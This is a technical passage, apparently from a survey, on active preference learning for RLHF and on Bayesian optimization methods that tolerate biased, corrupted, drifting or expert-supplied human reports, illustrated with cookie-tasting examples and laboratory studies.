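*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used an ensemble of 100 networks to train a nine-billion-parameter language model. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the software chose the pair for which the ensemble's predicted choice probabilities had the highest variance. This score keeps the Var(p) term of volume removal but drops the term that rewards random answers, so two identical responses score zero. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative,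 the lowest-scoring pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-scoring pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. But standard RLHF collected all its choices on responses from the original model, whereas the new method also updated the model after every 64 choices and used its latest responses for the next ones. Asghari and colleagues also tested frequent updates with randomly chosen pairs. This did better than standard RLHF but worse than the full method, so updating often and selecting the pairs both helped. They do not state how much of the tenfold saving came from each. Their claim of a thousandfold saving with a million choices is an extrapolation.

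A larger reward model, trained on human feedback, replaced people in the experiment. It simulated their choices with the logistic rule and also evaluated the final results. Choices simulated this way contain random errors, but they are not affected by fatigue, changing standards or the previous question.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of choosing pairs of responses to judge. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, an ensemble estimated their quality, and another language model judged the selected pair. The researchers used the resulting comparisons to train a language model and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how much each improved over its starting score, 0.506 for the language model and 0.290 for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the language-model column and below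 0.02 in the reward-model column as noise.

| How the software chose the pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that might be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One that might be the best, one that might be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
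| One from a large model, one from a small model, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparisons produced a worse language model than random selection did, and any improvement in the reward model was within noise. The two methods designed to find pairs with a large difference in quality did much better. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, they produced better language models than random selection did with 60,000. A pair with a clear winner gives the language model a distinct example of what to do and what to avoid, even when the reward model could have predicted the winner. Always pairing a large model's response with a small model's worked at least as well for the language model without any judgments, so uncertainty was not essential to this benefit. This shortcut was much less useful for the reward model.

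These results also explain why a good search method can collect poor training data. A search for the best response soon compares good responses with each other, which helps to find the best one but leaves few clear contrasts to learn from.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from another selection method, which chose prompts by the entropy of the language model's output and then chose pairs of responses with a large estimated difference in quality. The language models had up to seven billion parameters, and the judges were reward models or versions of GPT-5. Compared with choosing pairs at random, the method did not consistently increase how often the judges preferred the trained model, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

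Active selection did help the least stable model. With one judge, random selection reduced that model's average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 percentage points (standard deviation 15.9 between runs), while active selection left it almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and its entropy measure did not represent uncertainty about preferences, so their result does not contradict the gains that Asghari and colleagues obtained from an ensemble.

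*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) covers simulated control tasks, not language, and includes a test with choices made by real people. In the main experiments, a program always chose the behavior with the higher true reward, and active selection matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks. With choices collected from many people, no method predicted preferences well, and none of the active versions beat its random counterpart. The method was designed for a single person's preferences, so disagreement between people may have caused the failure. Asking the same group more questions would not remove that disagreement, and a model with only one reward function cannot represent it.

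## Optimizers designed to withstand wrong reports

Asking more questions cannot correct a person whose reports are always wrong in the same way. Researchers have designed optimizers that tolerate some false reports by assuming that the errors are limited in total, rare, or the same for every item. Unlike the models of purposeful steering, these methods do not model why a report is false. Their guarantees do not hold when a person makes a different kind of error from the one assumed.

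### Errors that the reports cannot reveal

A taster who marks down every sugary cookie by the same rule leads the search to the maximum of f + b, where f is the true value and b is the bias. No algorithm can detect this bias from the reports, however many it collects, because an unbiased taster whose true values were f(x) + b(x) would give the same reports.

Some biases in the reports do not change which input is best. Kirschner and Krause (2021) point out in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* that if every report is off by the same constant, nobody can recover the true level of f. The best input is still the same, because it depends only on differences between values, which the constant does not affect. Halving every value also leaves the best input unchanged. Both distortions can still change which inputs the optimizer queries, because the model's prior has a fixed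 mean and variance.

The table reuses the first three-recipe example, where the true values are 1, 1.5 and 0.2. The search starts at x = 0 and uses UCB with κ = 2 and fixed kernel settings. Each taster eventually tries all three recipes.

| Taster | Report at x = 0 | Report at x = 1 | Report at x = 2 | Second query | Recommended recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | x = 1 | x = 1 |
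| Subtracts 0.5 from everything | 0.5 | 1 | −0.3 | x = 2 | x = 1 |
| Halves everything | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1 | x = 2 | x = 1 |
| Subtracts 0.6 per unit of sugar (x) | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | x = 1 | x = 0 |

With the second and third tasters, the search takes a detour but still ends at the best recipe. With the taster who dislikes sugar, the search makes the same first two queries as with the truthful taster but recommends the wrong recipe.

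The size of the bias does limit the damage. If the search recommends x̂ when the best input is x*, then f(x̂) + b(x̂) must be at least f(x*) + b(x*), and so

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ b(x̂) − b(x*)

In the table, the bias differs by 0.6 between the two recipes, and the loss is 0.5. But nobody can calculate this limit from the reports alone either. Calculating it requires prior knowledge of the bias or an independent measurement of the same recipes.

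### A budget for false amounts

Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, allow an adversary to add a false amount cₜ(x) to each report, on top of the ordinary noise. The adversary may know f and can adapt to everything that has happened so far. The only restriction is a total budget C over the T queries:

Σₜ maxₓ |cₜ(x)| ≤ C

An ordinary UCB optimizer relies on a confidence band from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x). The multiplier β, which plays the role of κ, is large enough that the band contains f with high probability if the errors are only noise. A false low report near the maximum lowers the band and narrows it, because σ shrinks regardless of the value reported. Once the top of the band there falls below its top at a lesser peak, the optimizer stops querying near the maximum and never collects the true reports that would correct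 the mistake.

Bogunovic and colleagues illustrate this with an adversary who lowers reports near the maximum by a third of the function's maximum value, with the reductions totaling at most 3.5. Ordinary UCB soon stops querying that region and spends the rest of its 50 queries around a local peak.

They prove that the false amounts can move the posterior mean at x by at most (C/√λ)σ(x), where λ is the model's assumed noise variance. Adding C/√λ to β therefore makes the band wide enough to contain the truth again. In the three-recipe example, a taster who reports 0.5 instead of 1 uses a budget of C = 0.5. With λ = 0.01, the extra term is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is just enough because the true value was five standard deviations from the estimate.

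This protection has a drawback even when the person reports honestly. In the example, the multiplier rises from 2 to 7, so the second query goes to x = 2 after any report below about 2.9, including a truthful report of 1. A larger λ reduces the extra term, to 0.5 when λ = 1, but it also makes the model give every report less weight.

The false amounts add a term proportional to C√(Γ(T)T) to the usual upper bound on cumulative regret, where Γ(T) is the maximum information gain. Any method must incur some regret proportional to C. Suppose the best recipe scores Δ higher than the second best. An adversary can hide this difference by subtracting Δ from each report about the best recipe, and can do so for C/Δ reports before the budget runs out. Until then, the reports don't show that the best recipe is better, and each query of another recipe adds at least Δ to the regret.

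A small error in every report makes the method's regret bound useless. If a taster takes 0.1 off each score, C grows by 0.1 per query, and the bound soon exceeds the largest possible regret. Harmless and harmful errors also count equally against the budget. Taking 0.1 off every score leaves the best recipe in place, but it uses as much of the budget as taking 0.1 off only the best recipe's score and adding 0.1 to all the others.

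The method also requires C as an input, and nobody can say in advance how many points a polite taster will add in total. Bogunovic and colleagues first relax this requirement for a search whose reports are either all honest or false by at most a known total C. Their optimizer keeps two models and randomly assigns each report to the slow model with probability 1/C and otherwise to the fast one. The adversary cannot predict the draw, so on average the slow model receives only about 1/C of the total false amount, which is about 1. Its band therefore needs only modest widening. When the optimizer uses the fast model, it may not query any point that the slow model has ruled out. If the two bands contradict each other, the optimizer concludes that some reports are false and switches permanently to a band widened to allow for the full C.

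When C is unknown, the optimizer uses about log₂ T models and gives model ℓ a fraction 2^−ℓ of the queries. The models with small enough fractions are safe, whatever the value of C. This works in theory but suits long searches. With C = 10 and 30 tastings, the slow model in the two-model version would learn from about three tastings. In the version for unknown C, the most protected of the five models would learn from about one.

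### Averaging repeated answers

In the 2020 result, C multiplies a term that grows faster than √T. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) reduces the regret added by false reports to a term proportional to CΓ(T)^1.5. In each round, its optimizer selects a small set of uncertain inputs, queries each of them many times, and averages the answers for each input. It then drops every input whose upper confidence limit is below another input's lower limit.

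An error of 1 changes an average of 20 answers by only 0.05, so hiding an input's true value takes much more of the budget. If Γ(T) is 10 and constants are ignored, the factor that multiplies C falls from 316 to 32 in a search of 10,000 queries, but rises from 22 to 32 in a search of 50.

Each simulation ran for 50,000 queries with 100 candidate inputs, and the five kinds of attack had budgets of 50 or 100. The attacks usually began at the first query and continued until they used up the budget. Four of them kept ordinary UCB away from the maximum of an artificial function, and two did so in a simulated robot-pushing task. A budget of 50 averages only 0.001 per query, so a few false reports early on can do lasting damage.

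Both the new method and the older method with a widened band resisted all five attacks. The older method generally had lower regret, despite its weaker guarantee. Bogunovic and colleagues reduced the widening in both methods because the theoretical amount was too cautious. The experiments therefore support widening the band somewhat, but do not show that the new method is better in practice.

Averaging repeated answers has another weakness when a person gives them. The theory counts the false amount in each answer separately, but someone who remembers giving a cookie a 3 may give it another 3 to be consistent. Asking the same mistaken taster twenty times then uses twenty tastings and produces an average as wrong as the first answer.

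### Rare errors of any size

One typing mistake can use up any reasonable budget. A taster who enters 70 instead of 7 adds an error of 63. Heavy-tailed observation models allow for such mistakes by treating very large errors as unusual but possible. Under a normal distribution, the density at an error of five standard deviations is about 1/270,000 of the peak. Under a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the density at an error of five scale units is about 1/140 of the peak. A strange report can therefore count as a large error instead of pulling the model's estimate toward it.

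Suppose four people score one recipe 1, 1, 1 and 6. With normal errors and no prior information, the best estimate is the average, 2.25. With Student-t errors that have four degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5, it is about 1.1. But if the three people who gave a 1 had copied a neighbor and the person who gave a 6 had answered honestly, the Student-t model would discount the only correct score. It also could not detect a bias that shifted all four scores by the same amount.

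Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions*, limit the number of false reports and place no limit on their size. Their model fully trusts a report whose distance r from an expected value is at most L. Beyond that distance, it multiplies the noise variance for that report by

1 + (r − L)² / c²

where c sets how quickly trust declines. It also makes a small correction to the report itself. The formulas for the posterior mean and variance otherwise keep their usual form, so the model is quick to compute.

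The table shows the estimate at x = 0 after one report there. The expected value is 0, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, L is 2 and c is 0.1.

| Report | Estimate with an ordinary Gaussian process | Estimate with the robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 9.90 | 0.15 |

A report of 10 ends up with less influence than a report of 2. The model does not discount moderate lies, such as the false 0.5 in the three-recipe example and the false 1.2 in the four-candidate example, because they fall within the trusted range. It therefore protects against typing errors and broken equipment much better than against politeness or skilled steering.

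The simplest version uses zero as the expected value everywhere. A second version uses the estimates of a first robust model, so that it can detect an unusual report near a recipe with a known high value. However, early false reports can shift the expected value until honest reports look like outliers. Ezzerg and colleagues therefore keep the first model's expected value at zero. They prove that the average regret per query tends to zero over T queries if the number of false reports grows more slowly than about T^(1/4) for the simple version and T^(1/7) for the second. At the T^(1/4) rate, a search would have to be 16 times as long to tolerate twice as many false reports.

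In simulations, false reports were more frequent than the theorems allow. One test tuned an image classifier and replaced about five of its 140 results with −2, as if the machine had crashed. Ordinary UCB then avoided good settings, while the robust models and a method that discards outliers before fitting a Gaussian process performed well. In a test with 36 parameters and very noisy rewards, discarding outliers did worse than ordinary UCB. Ezzerg and colleagues suspect that the method discarded many good results.

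They also tested a Student-t process, which did worse than the robust models. The example with four scores used the Student-t distribution differently; here it gives heavy tails to the function as a whole. With the same kernel settings, the process's estimates follow an outlier just as closely as those of a Gaussian process, but its uncertainty, unlike a Gaussian process's, depends on how unexpected the outlier is.

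### People who are surer about some items than others

Errors can also come from ordinary noise that is larger for some items than for others. A chemist may compare familiar molecules more reliably than unfamiliar ones. Repeating a query can show where numerical ratings are noisy, but when someone wavers over a comparison, a model cannot easily distinguish options that are equally good from options that are hard to judge.

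Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski (2024), in *Anchor-Based Heteroscedastic Noise for Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, ask the person for reference examples before the search starts. These are items that the person expects to judge reliably. A formula measures how densely the reference examples lie around each design x, and this density q(x) sets the noise variance in the person's judgments:

σ²(x) = a exp(−q(x))

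With a = 1, a design far from every reference example has a variance of 1, and a design with q = 2 has a variance of 0.14. If two designs differ in utility by 0.5, the probit rule predicts that the person picks the better one 64% of the time when both are far from every reference example and 83% when both have q = 2.

The optimizer then subtracts a penalty for noise from its acquisition function, so it favors promising designs that are easy to judge. Sinaga and colleagues tested this on artificial functions and on stored preference data about 100 kinds of sushi and 85 candies. The reference examples were 13 representative kinds of sushi and 12 chocolate candies. The new methods usually chose less noisy comparisons. On the sushi task, they found designs with about as much utility as those from standard methods. On the candy task, two of the three new methods found better designs than the standard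 methods did.

The main measure in these tests was utility minus ten times the estimated noise. Reducing the estimated noise by 0.1 therefore counted as much as raising utility by 1, which favors methods that minimize the same noise estimate. The results are less impressive on ordinary utility, which is a fairer basis for comparison.

The search was faster when the reference examples lay near the best design, but a person who could reliably place them there would already know roughly where to look. If the best design is unlike anything familiar, the penalty pushes the search away from it. The noise estimate also stays fixed during the search, so it cannot reflect what the person learns or how tired they get. People can also be biased about familiar designs. A baker with strong habits might judge traditional cookies consistently but always rate them too highly.

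One version of the method uses a logistic rule that divides each utility by its own noise level. Uneven noise then changes which option the person is likely to prefer, as well as how consistent they are. Suppose a familiar design has a noise level of 0.5, an unfamiliar one has a noise level of 1, and both have a utility of 1. The rule gives a 73% chance that the person picks the familiar design, although neither is better. If both utilities are −1, the chance falls to 27%. The probit version gives 50% in both cases.

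### Researchers who rated the same idea twice

The remaining methods deal with drift, a change over time in the report the same item receives. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, looked for drift among 63 researchers at Duke University. Each person rated seven research ideas in each of two sessions, a median of 23 days apart. Six ideas in each session came from an AI system. The seventh was a control from a published paper in the person's field, and it appeared in both sessions without warning that it would return.

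Between the sessions, the researchers adjusted the AI system's scoring to match the first ratings and used the new scores to choose six ideas from the same 100 candidates for the second session. This was not a trial of Bayesian optimization, because the system made only one adjustment, picked the ideas as a batch, and did not use a model's uncertainty to choose each question.

On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI ideas in the second session scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first, but the unchanged control idea rose by 0.44 points. Once each person's own change on the control is subtracted, the AI ideas in the second session scored 0.16 points lower.

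The evidence for a general upward drift is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in the control runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true change could be zero. The interval for the corrected result, from −0.77 to 0.45, also includes improvements larger than the original 0.29. In a separate group of 24 people who rated the same seven ideas twice, scores rose by only 0.13, and the confidence interval for that rise also includes zero. The study therefore shows that the apparent improvement is unproven, a weaker conclusion than Zhang and colleagues' claim that it disappeared.

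The evidence for inconsistency is much stronger. Individual changes in the control's rating had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, five times the average change. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating must change by about 4.4 points before anyone can confidently call it a real change of opinion. They found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

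In Bayesian optimization, even a small upward drift in scores would favor late queries. Suppose a taster's scores rise by 0.02 with each tasting after the first. A recipe worth 7 gets 7.04 on the third tasting, while one worth 6.8 gets 7.18 on the twentieth. An optimizer that assumes a fixed f would rank the later recipe higher and might go on searching near it. The rising scores would also look like progress even if the recipes were no better.

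### Comparing two items in random order

As with a direct comparison, subtracting two scores given close together removes most of a drift that affects all items equally, but the order still matters. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.2, and the taster's scores drop by 0.3 from the first tasting to the second. With A first, the scores are 1 and 0.9, so A seems better by 0.1. With B first, they are 1.2 and 0.7, so B seems better by 0.5. If the order is decided by a coin flip, B leads by 0.2 on average, which is the true difference.

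Kirschner and Krause built an optimizer around this idea. Its guarantee depends on how much the error changes between the two queries in a pair, so the error can grow without limit. Unlike a budget, this condition allows every report to be false. In a simulation with a wavy downward drift, the regret of ordinary UCB grew in proportion to the number of queries, while the optimizer that used pairs was unaffected. When the errors came from an instrument that occasionally readjusted its range, ordinary UCB did about as well as the optimizer that used pairs.

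This protection requires that the error not depend on the item. Liu (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, calls errors that meet this condition weak corruption, and errors whose size depends on what the learner chose strong corruption. The taster who marks down sugary cookies introduces strong corruption, and subtracting one of that taster's scores from another leaves the difference in bias between the two cookies. Contrast between items also breaks the assumption, because if a rich cookie makes the next one taste plain, the error in the second score depends on the first cookie.

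### Forgetting old reports

Sometimes f itself changes, as when an artist adopts a new goal. Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, model this by letting the function change a little after every query:

fₜ₊₁(x) = √(1 − ε) fₜ(x) + √ε gₜ₊₁(x)

Each g is a new random function from the same Gaussian process, and ε sets the speed of the change. With ε = 0 the function is fixed, and with ε = 1 it is completely new each time. This is equivalent to multiplying the kernel by a factor that declines with the time between two reports:

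k(x, x′) (1 − ε)^(|t − t′|/2)

With ε = 0.1, the factor for two reports ten queries apart is 0.59. If a taster gives a recipe a score of 1 and the noise variance is 0.01, then ten queries later the estimate for that recipe has fallen from 0.99 to 0.58, and its standard deviation has grown from 0.10 to 0.81. The added uncertainty can lead UCB to return to old recipes, including ones that an early false report made look bad.

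Bogunovic and colleagues also tried deleting all the data at regular intervals. Both methods did much better than ordinary UCB on changing functions, and gradual forgetting did better than deletion. No method can make the average regret fall to zero if the function keeps changing at a fixed rate, because the optimizer has to keep finding the maximum again.

Regret here is the shortfall from the best value at the time of the query. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, 2026) proves that the average regret per query can be as low as about ε^(1/4) for the squared-exponential kernel, up to constants and logarithmic factors. If the function changed 16 times more slowly, this limit would roughly halve. The paper also shows that the UCB multiplier can stay constant, whereas earlier proofs needed it to grow during the search.

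The effective ε also depends on the time between queries. If ε is 0.01 per day and a person answers once a week, its effective value between answers is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 0.07. Old reports then become outdated after fewer queries, and the analysis by Mandl and Kekkonen suggests a smaller multiplier because there is less to gain from short-lived information.

The model assumes steady change, so it can fail when conditions switch suddenly. For example, after someone stops exercising, the optimizer would keep relying on their old answers about room temperature for too long. If they exercise again the next day, it will have lost much of the information from the day before. The model also doesn't correct a stable bias, because new reports contain the same error as the old ones.

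The kernel is also a poor description of someone who merely becomes stricter. It lets distant recipes change independently of each other, whereas a stricter taster lowers all the scores together. A better model for that person would be

y = f(x) + d(t) + noise

where f is fixed and d(t) is a shift that depends only on time. The optimizer could then correct the old scores and keep using them.

### Rating a control item again

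Repeated ratings of an unchanged control recipe give an estimate of d(t). Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated controls in every evaluation round and reporting how consistently people rate them.

Rating one control early and late in the search gives only a rough estimate of how much a single person's ratings shift. If ratings are as inconsistent as those of the Duke researchers, the difference between the two has a standard error of about 2.2 points. To reduce it to 0.44, the size of the average rise in the study, the person would have to rate the control about 26 times early and 26 times late. This assumes independent errors, so the person must not remember previous answers. Averaging over a group works better, and with one pair of ratings from each of 63 people, the standard error was about 0.28. Ratings of something concrete, like a cookie, may vary less than opinions about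 a research idea.

Correcting scores with a single control also works only if every item drifts by the same amount. Suppose a taster gradually tires of sugar and the control is a plain cookie. The control's score stays at 5 while every sweet recipe loses a point, so the correction is zero and sweet recipes tasted late still look worse than they should. Adding a sweet control would reveal the problem. If its score falls from 7 to 6 while the plain one stays at 5, f has changed in a way that depends on x, and subtracting one number from all the scores cannot correct it. The experimenter then has to decide whether the recipe should suit someone eating their first cookie of the day or their tenth.

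## Laboratories where instruments supply the values and experts advise

In many laboratories, an instrument supplies the function values and a scientist who knows the material gives advice. Measurements can then reveal bad advice, and the scientist may notice misleading measurements.

### Judging the quality of a film

Perovskites are crystalline materials used in solar cells. An earlier project had searched for the mixture of three components that best withstood heat, humidity and light. Perovskite films turn from dark to yellow as they degrade, so a camera recorded how much each one changed color over 7,000 minutes, or nearly five days. A smaller change counted as better.

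This reading was misleading for some high-cesium mixtures. Many of those films had separated into different crystal phases before the test began, which made them poor solar-cell material, and some were already yellow. They changed color little during the test and so appeared stable.

Tiihonen, Filstroff and colleagues (2022), in *More trustworthy Bayesian optimization of materials properties by adding humans*, proposed having a person judge the films by eye and tested the idea in simulation. One of the researchers graded photographs of 56 fresh films from 0 (good) to 3 (poor) without knowing their compositions. In the simulation, a Gaussian process fitted to these grades replaced the person, and another, fitted to the project's 112 aging tests, replaced the camera.

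In each round, the optimizer chose a mixture to test. The software requested a grade only if nobody had graded a similar mixture (within a tenth of the full range) and the estimated stability changed steeply around that point. The search continued even if the grade came late. A smooth function is nearly flat at its optimum, so this rule may lead to requests at the edges of a promising region but not at its center.

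The grades did not change the stability model or remove any readings from it. The software subtracted 1.5 from each grade, fitted a separate Gaussian process with mean m(x), and multiplied the expected improvement at each mixture by

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(m(x)/β))

Tiihonen and colleagues set β to 0.1, which they call conservative. At this setting, an estimated grade of 1 leaves 99% of the expected improvement, and a grade of 2 leaves less than 1%. No region's score falls to zero, but a difference of one grade in the middle of the scale changes the score by a factor of about 150.

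They ran 25 simulated searches of 100 rounds with each method and measured the distance between the mixture with the best reading and the best mixture in the region of good films. This distance was smaller after 15 rounds with the simulated person than after 100 rounds of ordinary Bayesian optimization. The person graded only about 5% of the films, and grading all of them added little. The best color-change reading, which is the usual measure of progress, was about the same with and without the person.

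A thermodynamic calculation also identified the cesium-rich region as unstable, which supports the grades. But the simulated person was perfectly consistent, whereas two photographed films of the same composition had received different grades. The method has no protection against a person's mistakes. Someone who mistook good films for bad ones would lower those films' scores by the same factor, and the search might never test them.

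### Accepting or rejecting a proposed experiment

Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, designed a method that uses measurements to limit the damage from bad advice. An expert sees a proposed experiment and either accepts or rejects it. The original version minimizes a cost. In the version for maximizing f, let U(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x) and L(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) be the upper and lower confidence limits from the measurements. Each step works as follows:

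1. The software finds xᵤ, the point with the highest U. This is what ordinary UCB would measure.
2. A separate model, fitted to the expert's earlier answers, estimates which points the expert would reject. The software uses it to find x꜀, a point that has a high U and that the expert seems likely to accept.
3. The software considers x꜀ only if U(x꜀) is at least as high as the highest L anywhere, and σ(xᵤ) ≤ ησ(x꜀). Otherwise it measures xᵤ without asking the expert.
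4. If x꜀ meets both conditions and the model is unsure how the expert would answer, the software asks. After a rejection, it updates the model and looks for a new point without measuring anything. If the expert accepts, or the model is already sure enough, it measures x꜀.

The value condition, on U, rules out points that the measurements have shown to be worse than another point. The uncertainty condition, on σ, stops the search from staying in the expert's favorite region. Each measurement there reduces σ(x꜀), and once σ(xᵤ) exceeds ησ(x꜀), the software measures xᵤ instead. Xu and colleagues used η = 3.

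The two conditions also limit the regret. If the confidence limits contain the truth, the best value f(x*) is at most U(xᵤ). The value condition implies that U(x꜀) is at least L(xᵤ), so f(x꜀) is at least L(xᵤ) − 2βσ(x꜀). Subtracting, and then applying the uncertainty condition, gives

f(x*) − f(x꜀) ≤ 2βσ(xᵤ) + 2βσ(x꜀) ≤ 2(1 + η)βσ(x꜀)

The expert's opinion does not appear in this limit. For the usual smooth kernels, the sum of the standard deviations grows more slowly than the number of measurements, so the average regret tends to zero even if the expert gives deliberately bad advice. Xu and colleagues call this a no-harm guarantee, because the limit on cumulative regret grows at the same rate as without an expert. Advice can still slow a particular search. Ordinary UCB has a limit of 2βσ(x) for each measurement, and with η = 3 the limit for an expert-guided measurement is four times as large.

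The theorem assumes that the kernel suits f, that the software has a valid bound on the function's size, and that measurement errors are independent and average zero. It makes similar smoothness assumptions about the expert's tendency to reject and treats that tendency as fixed.

Xu and colleagues also prove that questions to the expert become increasingly rare. For the squared-exponential kernel with d settings, the number of questions after T steps grows no faster than (log T)^(3(d+1)). With three settings and 200 steps, this expression is about 490 million, so the theorem gives no useful limit for a short search. In most of their simulations, however, the number of questions leveled off within 200 steps.

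Four battery researchers took part in tests on lithium-ion electrolytes, where the aim was to maximize conductivity.

| Electrolyte | What the experts knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mixture | Roughly the best amounts of two ingredients | Better than all the other methods |
| Mixture with methyl acetate | Nobody knew this solvent, but they could reason from similar ones | Better than all the other methods |
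| Polymer with ceramic nanoparticles | Their own choices did worse than random ones | About the same as ordinary Bayesian optimization |
| Ionic liquid | Their own choices did worse than random ones | About the same as ordinary Bayesian optimization |

The experts made a subtle mistake about the polymer. They expected that more ceramic would always help and that a medium particle size would be best, because small particles can clump together. In the data, a medium amount of ceramic was best and smaller particles were always better. Clumping did matter, but it affected the best amount of ceramic rather than the best particle size.

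These tests simulated battery experiments rather than making batteries. The software took its values from functions fitted to published data, and the experts labeled 50 random mixtures in advance so that a model could predict their later answers. The results support the claim that the method can use good advice and withstand bad advice, but the simulated advisers could not get tired or change their minds as results came in.

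### Influence that fades on a schedule

In CoExBO, an earlier method presented in *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2023), the expert chooses between two candidates in each round, with an explanation of why the software proposed them. The chosen candidate is then measured, and the software uses the choices to learn which designs the expert favors. These preferences affect later candidates, but their influence shrinks as measurements accumulate.

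CoExBO takes this idea from πBO, in which the expert states in advance how likely each point x is to be the best, written π(x). In round t, the software multiplies the acquisition function by π(x)^(γ/t), where γ sets how long the expert's belief matters. If γ = 10 and the expert considers the true optimum a tenth as likely as a favorite point, this weighting divides the optimum's score relative to the favorite's by 10 billion in the first round, by 10 in the tenth, and by about 1.26 in the hundredth.

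Adachi and colleagues also claim a no-harm guarantee, because the search eventually behaves like ordinary Bayesian optimization whatever the expert chooses. But the expert's influence fades equally fast whether the advice is good or bad, and a budget of 20 experiments could run out long before a wrong belief stops affecting the search. In the battery tests by Xu and colleagues, CoExBO performed poorly on the two electrolytes that the experts misjudged.

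### When the adviser also supplies the values

The value condition of Xu and colleagues compares advice with measurements, so it fails if the adviser can also falsify the measurements. In the three-recipe example, the true values at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1.5 and 0.2, and β = 2. The optimizer has a correct value of 1 at x = 0, and an adviser is convinced that x = 2 is best. Both conditions allow the optimizer to follow this advice, so it queries x = 2.

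| Value recorded at x = 2 | U at x = 2 | Highest L | Does x = 2 meet the value condition? | Recommendation after a true 1.5 at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, from an instrument | 0.40 | 0.79 | No | x = 1 |
| 1.6, from the adviser | 1.78 | 1.39 | Yes | x = 2 |

If an instrument supplies the value, the bad advice wastes one measurement. If the adviser supplies a false value instead, the report raises the upper limit at x = 2, so x = 2 meets the value condition. The uncertainty condition still sends the next query to x = 1, since it depends only on where earlier queries were made. But even if the report at x = 1 is truthful, x = 2 still has the highest estimate, so the search recommends it, although it is the worst of the three recipes.

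If the person's reports contain a consistent bias b(x), the theorem applies to f + b instead of f, provided this sum is smooth enough.

An instrument can cause the same problem if it measures the wrong thing. An expert would be right to reject cesium-rich perovskites, but if their color-change readings were clearly better than those of the good films, the value condition would eventually override that rejection. Tiihonen and colleagues use the person's judgment to correct the instrument, and Xu and colleagues use the instrument's readings to correct the person, but neither method can determine which of the two is wrong.

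### Choosing among distinct candidates

In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (Savage and del Rio Chanona, 2024), the expert chooses every experiment from a short list. One candidate is always the point ordinary Bayesian optimization would test. The software chooses the others to have high acquisition scores and to differ from one another.

The software measures how different the candidates are by the determinant of their kernel matrix. For two candidates and a kernel with variance 1, this is 1 − k(x₁, x₂)². With the squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 1, the determinant is 0.01 for points 0.1 units apart, 0.63 for points 1 unit apart, and 0.98 for points 2 units apart. The software balances this measure against the sum of the acquisition scores, so that the expert does not have to choose between nearly identical designs.

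In simulations where an expert chose among four candidates, the skill needed to beat ordinary Bayesian optimization depended on the noise. On two-dimensional functions without noise, the expert had to pick the best candidate 75% of the time. With noise equal to 5% of the function's range, choosing at random did about as well as the ordinary method, and with 10% noise it did better. Random choices probably helped by making the search explore more.

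Six chemical engineering postgraduates then tried the method on two simulated problems, designing a coiled reactor and controlling light and nitrogen to grow cyanobacteria. On average, they did better than ordinary Bayesian optimization on both. However, they could also choose up to eight starting designs, and much of the improvement in the cyanobacteria task came from those. The study also did not compare the participants with someone choosing at random from the same candidates. The results therefore do not show how much the participants' later choices contributed.

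One participant chose a candidate they expected to be poor in order "to stop it getting recommended". This worked because the algorithm learned only from measured designs. When a participant passed over a candidate, the model's estimate and uncertainty at that point did not change, so the candidate could keep its high score and be recommended again in the next round.

Suppose a candidate is far from every measured design, with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With κ = 2, its UCB score is 2, and it stays at 2 however often the expert passes over it. If the expert chooses it and the measurement is −0.5, with a noise variance of 0.01, the score falls to about −0.3. The expert had to run an experiment to give the algorithm information that a rejection could have provided without one.

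Like the participants in the steering study, this person was planning ahead, but influenced the search without giving a false value. The wasted experiment still added a correct measurement to the model. Two other participants wanted to say that they disliked every option, or never wanted to see a certain one again. Savage and del Rio Chanona left out a button for this because a mistaken rejection could exclude the best design. The method of Xu and colleagues is a compromise that records rejections in a separate model and can still measure a rejected region later.

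### Comparisons and measurements in one model

Experts can also give information about the function itself. In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026) use both measurements and an expert's comparisons to update a single Gaussian process. Measurements have normal errors, and comparisons follow the probit rule. At each step, the software can run an experiment or ask the expert which of two designs is better. It chooses the action with the highest expected gain per unit of cost:

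(expected highest posterior mean afterwards − highest posterior mean now) / cost

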